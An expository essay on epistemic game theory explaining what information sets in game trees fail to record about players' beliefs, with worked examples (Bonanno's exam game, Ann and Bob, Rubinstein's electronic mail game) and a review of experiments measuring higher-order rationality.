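# What information sets in game trees do not record about players' beliefs

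## What an information set records

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on the choices of several people. When the choices come one after another, theorists usually describe the situation with a game tree, or extensive form, which is a branching diagram of who moves when, what their options are, and what everyone gets at the end. Players often have to move without having seen everything that happened earlier, and theorists mark this on the tree with information sets. An information set is a group of positions where the same player moves and which the rules do not let her tell apart.

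A player also has beliefs about how the others play, whether they are rational and what they expect of her, and she may revise those beliefs when someone makes an unexpected move. Information sets record none of this. Since the 1980s, epistemic game theory has tried to model these beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes the field's aim as finding out how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality affect their choices.

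### A tree with one hidden move

Giacomo Bonanno (2015), in an open textbook, gives an example from his own exams. To discourage copying, he prints one version of the exam on white paper and another on pink, and hands them out so that neighbours never have the same colour. Because writing two exams is extra work, the students realise that he may be bluffing and that both colours may have the same questions. Suppose a student who has not studied is sitting next to a very good one. If he hands in a blank paper, his earlier grades will get him a C. If he copies, he gets an A when the versions are identical and an F when they differ, because the professor will catch him.

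The tree for this story begins at a point where the professor chooses between identical and different versions. Each choice leads to another point, where the student chooses between copying and leaving the paper blank, so there are four endings. Every point in the tree is a node, a position reached by one particular sequence of moves. The student cannot tell from the colour of the paper which of his two nodes he is at, so the modeller draws a loop around both. The two nodes inside it form his information set. The professor moves first, so there are no earlier moves for him to be unsure about, and his information set contains one node.

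Bonanno specifies the outcomes but not the payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A full game needs both. Suppose the student's payoffs are grade points, and the professor's payoff falls by 1 for the effort of making a second version and by 3 when someone copies and gets away with it.

| Professor prints | Student | Student's payoff | Professor's payoff |
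|---|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | copies | 4 (an A) | −3 |
| Identical versions | leaves it blank | 2 (a C) | 0 |
| Different versions | copies | 0 (an F) | −1 |
| Different versions | leaves it blank | 2 (a C) | −1 |

In Bonanno's definition, all nodes in an information set must offer the same options, since otherwise the player could tell from them which node she was at. Also, no node in the set can come after another on the same path.

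Information sets determine which strategies a player has. A strategy is a full plan that names one action for every information set the player has. The student has one information set and two actions, so he has two strategies. If the colour of the paper did give the professor's choice away, he would have two information sets and four strategies, including the one he would like to use, which is to copy if the versions are the same and stay blank if they differ. The loop removes that plan. A strategy also covers positions that the plan itself rules out. The strategy of a chess player who always opens with the king's pawn still includes a second move for games she began with the queen's pawn. This matters whenever someone else has to reason about what she would have done.

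Bonanno's definition also requires perfect recall, a condition that goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1953. A player has perfect recall when she remembers, at each of her moves, everything she knew at her earlier moves and every choice she made there. In the tree, this means that if one node in a player's information set comes after an action she took at an earlier information set, every node in that set must come after the same action. For example, if she chooses left or right and the two resulting nodes are in the same information set of hers, she has forgotten which she chose.

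Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, then for every way of randomising over whole plans in advance, there is a way of randomising separately at each information set that gives the same chance of reaching each node. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a plan that is best at the outset is therefore also the one a player would follow by choosing well at each step. Without perfect recall, the two plans can differ.

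### What the device was for

*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) credits von Neumann with introducing information sets, to model games in which players do not see one or more of the previous moves. He and Oskar Morgenstern built their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, around games described this way, using the language of sets. In 1953 Kuhn turned the description into a tree, partly because he thought a picture made the handling of information clearer, and his version became standard.

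Kuhn's version is also more general. *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1999) points out that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's class of games, all the nodes in an information set lie the same number of moves from the start, so a player always knows how many moves have been made. Kuhn's trees allow for a player who does not know this. In another of Bonanno's examples, an employer phones one of two candidates with an offer, and if she declines, he phones the other without mentioning the first offer. A candidate who gets a call cannot tell whether one move has been made or two, so she cannot plan to accept if she was called first and refuse if she was called second.

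In both versions, the information set records only which past moves the rules let a player know about when she has to move. It does not record when those moves were made, so it makes no difference to the exam game whether the professor wrote the exam last week or is deciding now in another room. Schulte and Delgrande (2004), in *Representing von Neumann–Morgenstern games in the situation calculus*, give an example with two internet servers. The first receives a news item, either politics or show business, and may pass it to the second, which then decides whom to send it to. In one story, the message is in code and the second server cannot read its type. In the other, there is no code, but the second server has to make its decision regardless of what arrives. The same tree represents both stories because the second server has the same information to go on when it chooses.

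Schulte and Delgrande say that an information set defines everything an agent knows when it makes a decision. That is reasonable for the servers, where the only uncertainty is which events have occurred, but less true of the student.

### Knowledge, belief and common knowledge

At an information set, a player "knows" whatever is true at every node in the set. The student knows that the professor has already made his choice, since this is true at both nodes, but does not know that the versions differ, since this is true at only one. This knowledge cannot be mistaken, because the actual position is always one of the nodes in the set. Beliefs are probabilities, and they can be badly wrong. Two students with the same knowledge may hold opposite beliefs about the professor.

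Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The later steps can affect how people play. Bonanno describes a game in which Ann picks a red or black card, shows it to Bob and puts it face down. Carla then comes in, Bob tells her a colour, truthfully or not, and she wins money from the other two if she guesses right. If Carla had been watching through the keyhole, all three would know the colour, but Ann and Bob would not know that Carla knew, so Bob would still choose what to tell her as if he could mislead her.

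Game theorists normally assume that the tree itself is common knowledge, including the order of moves, the options, the payoffs and the loops. The tree doesn't show this assumption, but because of it, Carla knows that Bob has seen the card, Bob knows that she knows this, and so on. A tree therefore does record a limited amount of knowledge about knowledge, because every player knows who will have seen which moves by the time each person has to act. If players are unsure of the game itself, the original tree is wrong. For example, if Carla may or may not have peeked through the keyhole, the modeller needs a bigger tree that opens with a chance move, hidden from Ann and Bob, that determines whether she peeked. The bigger tree must then be common knowledge too. The economist John Harsanyi turned this into a general method in 1967–68, using labels called types.

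### Four kinds of uncertainty

An information set covers only part of a player's ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes four things a player may be unsure of, and the exam game contains an example of each.

A player may be unsure which moves the others have already made, which theorists call imperfect information. The student has imperfect information about the two versions, and the loop around his nodes fully represents it.

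A player may be unsure of the rules or the payoffs, which is called incomplete information. For example, the student might not know how much the professor minds the extra work. An information set does not represent this uncertainty unless the modeller first enlarges the tree using Harsanyi's method.

Players can also be uncertain about what the others will do, which is called strategic uncertainty. The professor is the better example here. His information set is a single node, so he is perfectly informed by the standard of the tree, but he does not know whether the student will copy.

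The last kind of doubt is about what the other players are thinking. Bonanno remarks that for his purpose it does not matter whether the two versions really differ, only that the students believe they do. The coloured paper is thus meant only to produce a belief, and the tree has no place to record whether it has succeeded.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the four kinds may overlap and may not be the whole list. Two of them overlap in the student's case, because his doubt about a past move and his doubt about the professor's strategy are about the same fact. The loop shows only that two possibilities remain open, not how likely he thinks each one is.

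### The gap

The student's choice depends on what the information set leaves out. Game theorists call a player rational when she chooses whatever maximises her expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how probable she thinks each is. Let *p* be the probability that the student gives to identical versions. His expected payoff from copying is 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 4*p*, and his payoff from leaving the page blank is always 2, so he should copy if *p* is above one half. A student who thinks the professor is lazy and puts *p* at 0.8 expects 3.2 from copying, so he copies. A student who puts *p* at 0.2 expects only 0.8, so he leaves the page blank. Both are rational, and they have the same information set, options and payoffs. They choose differently because they have different conjectures, the probabilities a player gives to the other players' strategies, which are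 not part of the tree.

Joseph Halpern, in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, a paper based on a talk he gave in 2000, treats it as well known that information sets cannot capture "beliefs one player has about what strategy the other player is using". He writes that they also cannot capture rationality or common knowledge of rationality. The exam tree has the same branches, one for copying and one for staying blank, whether the student weighs the odds, tosses a coin or panics. Because the tree does not distinguish a rational student from a panicking one, it cannot represent the professor's opinion about which of them he is facing, or the student's opinion of that opinion.

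A solution concept can supply a value for *p*. The usual one is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The exam game has exactly one. If *q* is the chance that the student copies, the professor loses 3*q* on average by printing identical versions and 1 by printing different versions, so he is indifferent when *q* is one third. The student is indifferent when *p* is one half. In equilibrium, the professor prints identical versions half the time and the student copies a third of the time.

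But the probability of one half comes from the equilibrium assumption, which the theorist has added to the tree. Neither player has to hold the belief that equilibrium assigns him, and a student who is sure the professor is lazy has not misunderstood the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that theorists disagree over whether such probabilities represent deliberate randomising or something else, such as the opponents' uncertainty. On the second reading, the professor does not randomise, and the one half is the student's conjecture about what the professor will do.

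Halpern thinks the remedy can be simple. The modeller can include a player's strategy and her beliefs about other players' strategies in the description of her state. A game tree lacks them because its makers put in something else. How much to include, and what problems follow, depends on the game.

Seven games show different things that information sets leave out about players' beliefs. A small game with one hidden move shows how to write down a belief about another player's strategy, using a space of complete descriptions called states. The difficulty in the electronic mail game is beliefs about beliefs, which can be described with types. A game with a forgetful player who changes plan halfway raises the question of whether players know their own strategies. A game in which every move is visible isolates common knowledge of rationality, since none of its information sets has more than one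 node. In another game, a player refuses a safe outside option, and her opponent must interpret a move he did not expect. A trust game adds guilt, so that a player's payoff depends on what someone else believed. The poker example concerns what players know while they wait for their turn, which the standard tree does not record.

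## A hidden move: what one player believes about another's strategy

Ann picks Left or Right. Bob, who does not see her choice, then picks l or r, and the game ends. In the table, the first number in each pair is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob picks l | Bob picks r |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Left | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Ann picks Right | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

The tree has the same shape as the one for the exam game, with a single node for Ann and a loop around Bob's two nodes. But the student had little evidence about what the professor had printed, while Bob has a good clue to what Ann did. If he picks l, she gets 3 from Left and 1 from Right. If he picks r, she gets 2 from Left and 0 from Right. Left is better for her either way, which means that Left strictly dominates Right.

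Bob earns 2 from l if Ann picked Left, and 3 from r if she picked Right. Otherwise he gets nothing. Let *b* be the probability he gives to Left. He expects 2*b* from l and 3(1 − *b*) from r, so he should pick l only if *b* is at least 3/5.

Bob might be certain that Ann is rational. He then works out that she picked Left, sets *b* to 1 and picks l. Or he might think Ann may not have read the rules, and treat her choice as a coin toss. At *b* = 1/2 he expects 1 from l and 1.5 from r, so he picks r. If Ann picked Left, he gets 2 in the first case and nothing in the second. The tree and the information set are the same in both cases, even though in the first he is sure which of the set's two nodes he is at.

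### Why "Ann is rational" is not a set of nodes

Cutting the loop to represent the first Bob, so that each of his nodes stands alone, would change the game to one in which Bob sees Ann's move and can respond to it. The first Bob is confident that Ann picked Left but can't see her move, so if she picked Right, he will still pick l and get nothing.

We could also keep the loop and mark "Ann is rational" as true at the node after Left and false at the node after Right, but this works here only because Left is best for Ann whatever she believes about Bob. Suppose her payoff when she picks Right and Bob picks r were 4 instead of 0. If she thinks Bob will pick l with probability *a*, she expects 2 + *a* from Left and 4 − 3*a* from Right, so Left is at least as good as Right only when *a* is at least 1/2. Picking Left is then rational if she expects l but not if she expects r, and it leads to the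 same node in both cases.

A node records only past moves. Whether a player is rational depends on how their strategy relates to their beliefs and the payoffs, so no grouping of nodes can identify the rational players.

### States in place of nodes

The usual solution is to replace nodes with states. A state is a complete description of the situation, including what each player does, knows and believes. Halpern traces the idea to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann brought it into game theory in his 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*.

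Three states are enough to hold both versions of Bob.

| State | Ann picks | Bob picks | Probability Bob gives to Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Left | l | 1 |
| y | Left | r | 1/2 |
| z | Right | r | 1/2 |

Each player also has a partition, which divides the states into cells of states she cannot tell apart. Bob's cells are {x} and {y, z}, so at x he knows that Ann picked Left, and at y or z he does not know which move she picked. Ann's cells are {x, y} and {z}, because she knows her own move but not which Bob she is facing.

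The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls a player's cell her information set, but a cell differs from the loop in a tree. The loop groups positions in the game and appears only where a player is about to move, while a cell groups whole descriptions, and every player has one at every state. The usual models describe the stage at which the players have made their choices but have not learned the others'. A player's strategy must therefore be the same throughout each of her cells, or she would not know what she had chosen.

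An event is any set of states, so "Ann picks Left" is the event {x, y}. A player knows an event at a state if her cell at that state lies entirely inside the event. Bob's knowledge operator turns an event E into K_Bob(E), the set of states where Bob knows E. Here K_Bob(Ann picks Left) = {x}. As at an information set, a player never knows anything false. When she knows something, she knows that she knows it, and when she does not know it, she knows that too.

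K_Bob(E) is itself an event, so knowledge operators can apply to it too, and the model needs nothing extra to express beliefs about beliefs. Ann is rational at x and y, so the event "Ann is rational" is {x, y}, and Bob knows it only at x. Ann's cell at x is {x, y}, which is not inside {x}, so she doesn't know that he knows it. Even at x, where Bob has worked out what she did, Ann thinks he may believe she chooses by tossing a coin.

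Common knowledge requires every step of an endless chain like this one, but Aumann found a shortcut for checking it. A walk starts at the actual state, moves to any state in Ann's cell, then to any state in Bob's cell around that one, and so on. E is common knowledge exactly when no such walk can leave E. The sets of states that these walks cover form the finest partition whose cells never split a cell of Ann's or Bob's. This is called the finest common coarsening of the two players' partitions. Ann's cell at x contains y, and Bob's cell at y contains z, where Ann is irrational, so her rationality is not common knowledge at any of the three states. If x were the only state, her rationality would be common knowledge.

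### Two states with the same moves

It is tempting to use one state for each combination of strategies and stop there. Halpern has an example with five states that shows why this is not enough. Player 1 moves, then player 2, and then player 1 may move again without having seen what player 2 did. A strategy for player 1 therefore names two actions, such as aa or ad, and player 2 chooses A or D. The states are:

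- w1 and w5, where the players use aa and A;
- w2, where they use aa and D;
- w3, where they use ad and A;
- w4, where they use ad and D.

Player 2's cells among the states where he plays A are {w1, w3} and {w5}. He knows player 1's strategy at w5, but at w1 he thinks player 1 may be using ad instead. Both players act the same way in w1 and w5, so the path through the tree is the same and no description in terms of moves could distinguish the two states.

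Using one state per combination also builds in an assumption about what players know of each other. In the Ann and Bob game it would give four states, with the rows of the payoff table as Ann's cells and the columns as Bob's. Each player would know her own choice and nothing about the other's. But then Ann would know at every state that Bob doesn't know her choice, so the model could not include a confident Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy addresses a similar case by adding a fifth state, where Bob does know, but notes that the new state brings new assumptions. For instance, the Bob who knows Ann's choice might be sure that she cannot predict his. This raises the question of whether a modeller can ever add enough states to avoid such assumptions, which also arises with type spaces, the other standard way of representing beliefs about beliefs.

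Some readers also object that including a player's own choice in the state seems to leave her no freedom. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, answer that each player may do whatever she likes, and that if she does something else, the state is different. On their view, such a model is a language for describing what players do and believe, and does not recommend or explain any choice.

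Halpern points out that a state space, unlike a tree, does a poor job of showing who moves when and what the options are. It doesn't represent time, so it is hard to express a thought like "after I move, my opponent will no longer know where he is". He thinks a more serious fault, which trees share, is that it doesn't make clear where a player's knowledge comes from. In the three-state model, for example, Bob knows at x that Ann picked Left because the modeller drew the cell that way.

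### From common belief in rationality to eliminated strategies

A player's cell contains the states she considers possible. To determine when she is rational, the modeller also needs the probabilities she gives to those states. She is rational at a state if her strategy there has the highest expected payoff, given those probabilities. The states at which everyone is rational then form an event too. In the three-state model, Bob is rational at all three states, because l is best for him at x and r is best at y and z. Ann is rational at x and y, so everyone is rational at x and y.

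Probabilities can also represent beliefs that may be wrong. If Bob's cell is {y, z} and he gives probability one to y, he is certain that Ann picked Left but does not know it, and at z he is mistaken. Theorists usually work with this kind of certainty, and define common belief by replacing "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "gives probability one to".

If players are rational and there is common belief in their rationality, they play only strategies that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, because it is worse than some alternative under every belief she could hold. If she also believes the others are rational, she gives their dominated strategies probability zero, and some of her own strategies may now be worse than an alternative under every belief she has left. If she believes the others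 have reasoned this far, she may rule out more strategies, and so on until none can be removed. In the Ann and Bob game, Right is eliminated first. Bob then gets 0 from r and 2 from l, so r is eliminated next, leaving only Left and l.

The first round of elimination removes Right because Ann is rational, and the second removes r because Bob is rational and believes that Ann is. Neither round depends on what Ann believes about Bob, so this game doesn't require full common belief in rationality. A game with a longer chain of players would require more levels of belief.

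The converse also holds, since every strategy that survives elimination is consistent with common belief in rationality. A surviving strategy must be a best reply to some belief about the others' surviving strategies, or another round would have removed it. We can therefore build a model whose states contain only surviving strategies, including this one, and give each player at each state a belief that supports what she does there. Everyone is then rational at every state, so rationality is common knowledge, and the strategy is played at some state. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, credit the result in both directions to Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1987.

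Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce had separately defined such strategies in 1984 and called them rationalizable. Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang derived them from explicit assumptions about players' beliefs in 1988. With three or more players, the 1987 result can admit more strategies, because it lets each player believe that her opponents' choices are correlated, while Bernheim and Pearce required her to treat them as independent. A strategy must also count as strictly dominated if it is worse than a random mixture of other strategies, but neither point affects Ann and Bob.

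In many games, common belief in rationality rules out very little. In the exam game, every strategy of either player is a best reply to some belief about the other's strategy, so none can be eliminated. All four endings are therefore consistent with common belief in rationality.

### What Nash equilibrium needs in addition

Players who are rational, and believe each other to be rational, may still not play the equilibrium of the exam game. Many theorists used to think that equilibrium also required common knowledge of the equilibrium itself. Aumann and Brandenburger, who quote several eminent authors saying this and had written similar things themselves, found that two players need much less.

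Their simplest observation is that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others are doing, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, because each is giving a best reply to the others' actual actions. No player needs to know that any other is rational. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin both do best by matching, and they have settled on the worse of two ways to match. Each knows the other's action, yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is irrational.

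Their main results concern equilibria like the one in the exam game, where the probabilities stand for what the players expect of each other. If each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Here, knowing something means giving it probability one. In the exam game, suppose the student puts the chance of identical versions at 0.8. If the professor knows this and knows the student is rational, he is certain that the student will copy, so he prints different versions. But the student knows what the professor expects and knows that he is rational, so the student should be certain of different versions, which contradicts the 0.8. Any number above one half fails in the same way, and any number below it fails by the reverse argument. At one half, the student thinks the professor might print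 either, so each must be a best choice for the professor, which happens only if he puts the chance of copying at one third.

Each step of that argument uses what one player knows about the other. The student doesn't need to know that the professor knows that he knows, so the argument doesn't require common knowledge.

With three players, Aumann and Brandenburger also need the conjectures to be common knowledge and the players to have a common prior, which means that any differences between their probabilities come only from differences in what they have learned. Their examples show that neither condition can be dropped. In one, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, a game where one wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In equilibrium the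 chance of a match is one half, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the safe 2. But in one state of the example, Matt puts the chance of a match at 3/4 and bets, expecting 2.25. At that state the players have a common prior, everyone's rationality is common knowledge, and all three know each other's conjectures. They even agree about how likely each side of each coin is. They are still not in equilibrium, because the conjectures are known but not commonly known. A larger version of the example can add any finite number of further levels of knowledge, and the players will still not be in equilibrium.

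Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how one player could know another's conjecture with a car buyer who has seen the same statistics about customers as the salesman, and so knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of the story. It is hard to see how three strangers could reach common knowledge of conjectures this way, which makes the epistemic case for Nash equilibrium rather weak in games with more than two players.

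### Two defences of the information set

A defender of the game tree could reply that an information set represents only a rule about what Bob is told, and that he is free to work out more. Li and Wang (2015) examine this position in *From rules to runs*, using a game very close to Ann and Bob's, where player 2 can tell where she is because she knows what a rational player 1 would prefer. They distinguish the rules of a game from its runs, the ways that play can actually unfold, and say that theorists officially treat information sets as rules while relying on ideas that only make sense for runs. Perfect recall is one such idea, because the rules can determine what a player is told but not whether she remembers it.

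Their own proposal separates the rules of the game from assumptions about the players. The rules specify the available moves and the information each player receives at each point. The assumptions cover what the players are unsure of at the start, how well they observe each other's actions, and how they update on what they learn. Combining the two produces the runs. In a card game, for example, the rules may give a player the same information in two positions that differ only in whether an opponent holds the three of spades. If she remembers seeing that card played earlier, she can rule out the position in which the opponent holds it.

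This seems right as a defence of the loop around Bob's nodes. The rules don't tell him what Ann did, even though he is sure of it, and he must still choose a single action for both nodes, as the loop requires. But if we accept this defence, Bob's certainty belongs outside the tree. His inference also depends on the premise that Ann wants the larger number. Li and Wang's definitions of the rules and of what players observe contain no payoffs, so that premise would have to come from somewhere else.

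The other defence is to write probabilities on the nodes, as David Kreps and Robert Wilson did in 1982. They combined a strategy for every player with a probability distribution over the nodes in each information set, and called the result an assessment. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions. First, at every information set, the player's strategy from there on must be a best reply, given the probabilities on the nodes and the others' strategies. Second, the probabilities must fit the strategies, meaning they are the limit of what a player would calculate if everyone took every action with at least some tiny chance. The second condition supplies probabilities even at information sets that the strategies never reach, which matters when someone makes an unexpected move.

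Bob's new number, *b*, can be 1 or 1/2, so an assessment can distinguish the two versions of him, which the bare tree could not do. In sequential equilibrium, Ann plays Left, so *b* must equal 1 to match her strategy, and Bob plays l. This excludes the coin-toss Bob, whose *b* is 1/2, even though he may have good grounds for doubting Ann.

The number *b* does not record why Bob holds his belief. Suppose one Bob is sure of Left because Ann is rational, and another is sure of it because she always picks Left out of habit. Both have *b* = 1 and both pick l. If Ann's payoffs are swapped so that Right is better for her whatever happens, and Bob's stay the same, the first Bob switches to r and the second doesn't. An assessment also contains only one strategy for Ann, which everyone takes as given, so it cannot represent Ann's beliefs about which Bob she is facing. Halpern and Moses show that sequential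 equilibrium can be described in terms of common knowledge of rationality, but they have to return to a model with states to do so.

### How many steps people take

Experimenters can also measure beliefs in the laboratory by swapping a distant player's payoffs and observing who reacts. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used this method to estimate how many people are rational, how many believe others are rational, and how many levels further such beliefs extend.

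The games have four players, who choose at the same time from three actions each. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a strictly dominant action, so she is in Ann's position and player 3 is in Bob's. The two versions of the game differ only in player 4's payoffs, which are rearranged so that a different action is dominant. Every subject played every role in both versions, making eight choices in all.

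Players 1, 2 and 3 have the same payoffs in both versions. A subject playing as player 3 therefore has a reason to change his action only if he expects player 4 to act on her payoffs. Player 2 has a reason to change only if he also expects player 3 to expect this, and player 1 needs one more step of reasoning. Kneeland assumed that people who don't reason as far as player 4 will not react to changes in her payoffs.

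| Order of rationality | Roles in which the subject changes action | What it takes | Share at this order or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | She is rational | 93% |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | She also believes others are rational | 71% |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 2 | She also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| 4 | All four | She takes one further step | 22% |

Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) lists the choices of all 116 subjects. They earned $5 for turning up plus their winnings from one game drawn at random, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game, and saw no results until the end. The choices of 79 subjects matched one of the four patterns exactly, and most of the others differed from a pattern by one choice.

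If these shares carried over to Ann and Bob, about seven in ten people in Bob's place would pick l. But fewer than half reached the next step, and common belief in rationality requires every step. On these figures, theorists can rely on one or two rounds of elimination, but a prediction that needs four rounds will be wrong about most people.

The experiment cannot show whether someone who stops at order 2 is unable to reason further or doubts that other people do. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, tried to separate the two. They ran ring games with students at National Taiwan University and kept 293 of them for the analysis. In one condition, students played against computers and read that these computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that everyone does the same, and believe that everyone knows this about the computers. In the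 other, students played against choices that earlier human subjects had made.

Over 97 per cent chose the dominant action as player 4 in both conditions. In the other three roles, equilibrium choices were 10 to 15 percentage points more common against computers than against people. The difference was clearest for player 2, where 37 per cent made both equilibrium choices against computers and 23 per cent did so against people. Because the same individuals reasoned further when they had grounds to trust their opponents' reasoning, Kneeland's shares must partly reflect doubt about others. Doubt cannot be the whole explanation, since most students did not make both equilibrium choices as player 2 even against opponents they had been told were rational.

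Many of them instead played safe, choosing the action with the best worst case. Chen and colleagues found that 38 per cent of students in the role of player 1 did this in both versions against computers, and 44 per cent against people. In Kneeland's data, 13 of the 16 subjects who fit order 1 exactly chose the safe action every time they were player 1, 2 or 3. A person who has no idea what her neighbour will do might sensibly play that way, and she would be classified as taking a single step of reasoning.

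There are also doubts about Kneeland's identifying assumption. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three quarters of the subjects changed their actions between two identical ring games. If people switch for no reason, a switch is weaker evidence that they have thought about player 4. Chen and colleagues therefore sort subjects by how many rounds of elimination their choices would survive, regardless of whether they changed actions.

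The order that a person shows may also depend on the game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can distort the measurement enough to invalidate it. When they compared the same people's results in ring games and a number-guessing game, the correlation was only 0.10. Chen and colleagues found more stability when students played against computers, but the 38 per cent or so who showed the same order in ring games and guessing games were only 6 points more than expected by chance. Against human choices, the result did not differ significantly from chance. It seems safest to read the 93, 71, 44 and 22 per cent as facts about how people play ring games against other people.

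All of these methods also rank players by how many steps ahead they reason, and assume that each player thinks the others reason fewer steps than she does. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, consider players who don't fit this ranking, such as someone who thinks her opponent can reason further than she can. They propose a way to detect such players and test it in an experiment. Someone who thinks this about her opponent cannot turn her belief about his reasoning into a prediction of what he will do.

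## The electronic mail game: beliefs about beliefs

In the last game, Bob could not see what Ann had done. In the next one, he and Ann want to choose the same action, and each needs to know what the other knows. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, relates it to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals can win only by attacking together and their messages may not get through. Information sets record what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge, what he knows about her knowledge of his, and so on to any depth.

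Ann and Bob each choose to hold or to go. On an ordinary day they do best if both hold, and on a special day they do best if both go. A player who goes alone does badly on any day. The payoffs below fit this description, with Ann's listed first.

| | Bob holds | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, Ann holds | 2, 2 | 1, −3 |
| Ordinary day, Ann goes | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Special day, Ann holds | 0, 0 | 1, −3 |
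| Special day, Ann goes | −3, 1 | 2, 2 |

On an ordinary day, holding is better whatever the other player does. On a special day, Ann's better choice depends on the probability *q* she assigns to Bob going. She expects 2*q* − 3(1 − *q*) from going and *q* from holding, so she should go only if *q* is above 3/4.

Chance makes the day ordinary with probability 0.51 and special with probability 0.49, the odds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Ann learns which it is. On a special day her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of getting lost, and the exchange stops as soon as one does. If *e* is 0.1, a special day produces ten messages on average. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own machine has sent, and then make their choices.

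| Messages sent in all | Day | Probability | Ann's screen | Bob's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary | 0.510 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | special | 0.049 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | special | 0.044 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | special | 0.040 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | special | 0.036 | 2 | 2 |

The table goes on without end. If we number the situations by messages sent, Ann's information sets are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, while Bob's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. In the tree, each of Bob's information sets contains four nodes rather than two, because he doesn't see Ann's choice either.

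### The unanswered message

Suppose it is a special day and Ann has heard nothing back. Either her message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The first is more likely, because Bob's confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. Her message gets lost with probability *e*, and his with probability (1 − *e*)*e*, so she gives probability *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*) to the loss of her own message. At *e* = 0.1 this is 0.526. It stays above one half however small *e* is, so a more reliable network would not change which loss she thinks is more likely.

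We can work out what each player does from the top of the table down. Ann holds on an ordinary day. If Bob's screen shows 0, he assigns an ordinary day a probability of 0.51/(0.51 + 0.049), about 0.91. He would then almost certainly lose 3 by going, so he holds as well.

When Ann's screen shows 1, she gives probability 0.526 to Bob's screen showing 0, in which case he holds. Her expected payoff from going is therefore at most 0.526 × (−3) + 0.474 × 2, or about −0.63. Holding never gives her less than 0, so she holds. When Bob's screen shows 1, he knows the day is special, but he gives probability 0.526 to the loss of his own confirmation. In that case Ann's screen shows 1 and she holds, so he holds too. The same reasoning applies to every later number, so the players never go, however many messages they have exchanged.

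After four messages, both know the day is special, Ann knows that Bob knows, and Bob knows that she knows that he knows. But the walks from the previous section still lead back to an ordinary day. Ann thinks the number of messages might be 3. If it were, Bob would think it might be 2, in which case Ann would think it might be 1, and then Bob would think it might be 0. Each further message makes this walk one step longer, and no number of messages removes it. Rubinstein concludes that even when many statements like "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows" are true, the players' situation is very different from common knowledge.

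The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only student who knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge. Similarly, if Ann told Bob about the special day in person rather than by email, it would be common knowledge between them, and both going would be an equilibrium, as would both holding.

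### Silence as bad news

People can coordinate without common knowledge if the game is changed slightly. Suppose Bob's machine can't reply. Then there is an equilibrium in which Ann goes on every special day and Bob goes if he receives her message. Ann now gives probability 0.9 to his having received it, so she expects 1.5 from going and 0.9 from holding. When Bob has a message, he is certain that she goes, so he does best to go too. The players go together on nine special days out of ten.

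Ann knows less in this version because she never hears from Bob, but this helps her because she can't infer anything from his silence. Once Bob's machine confirms messages, a missing confirmation raises her probability that a message was lost from 0.1 to 0.526, which starts the chain of reasoning that makes the plan fail.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a related conclusion with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages rarely fail, the players can take the risky but more rewarding action even though the game is at most mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows it. The paper suggests paying less attention to how many levels of knowledge players have and more to how they communicate. *Faulty Communication*, by contrast, finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic message timing, and with groups of more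 than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. The result therefore doesn't depend on the two-computer setup, but it depends on who hears from whom.

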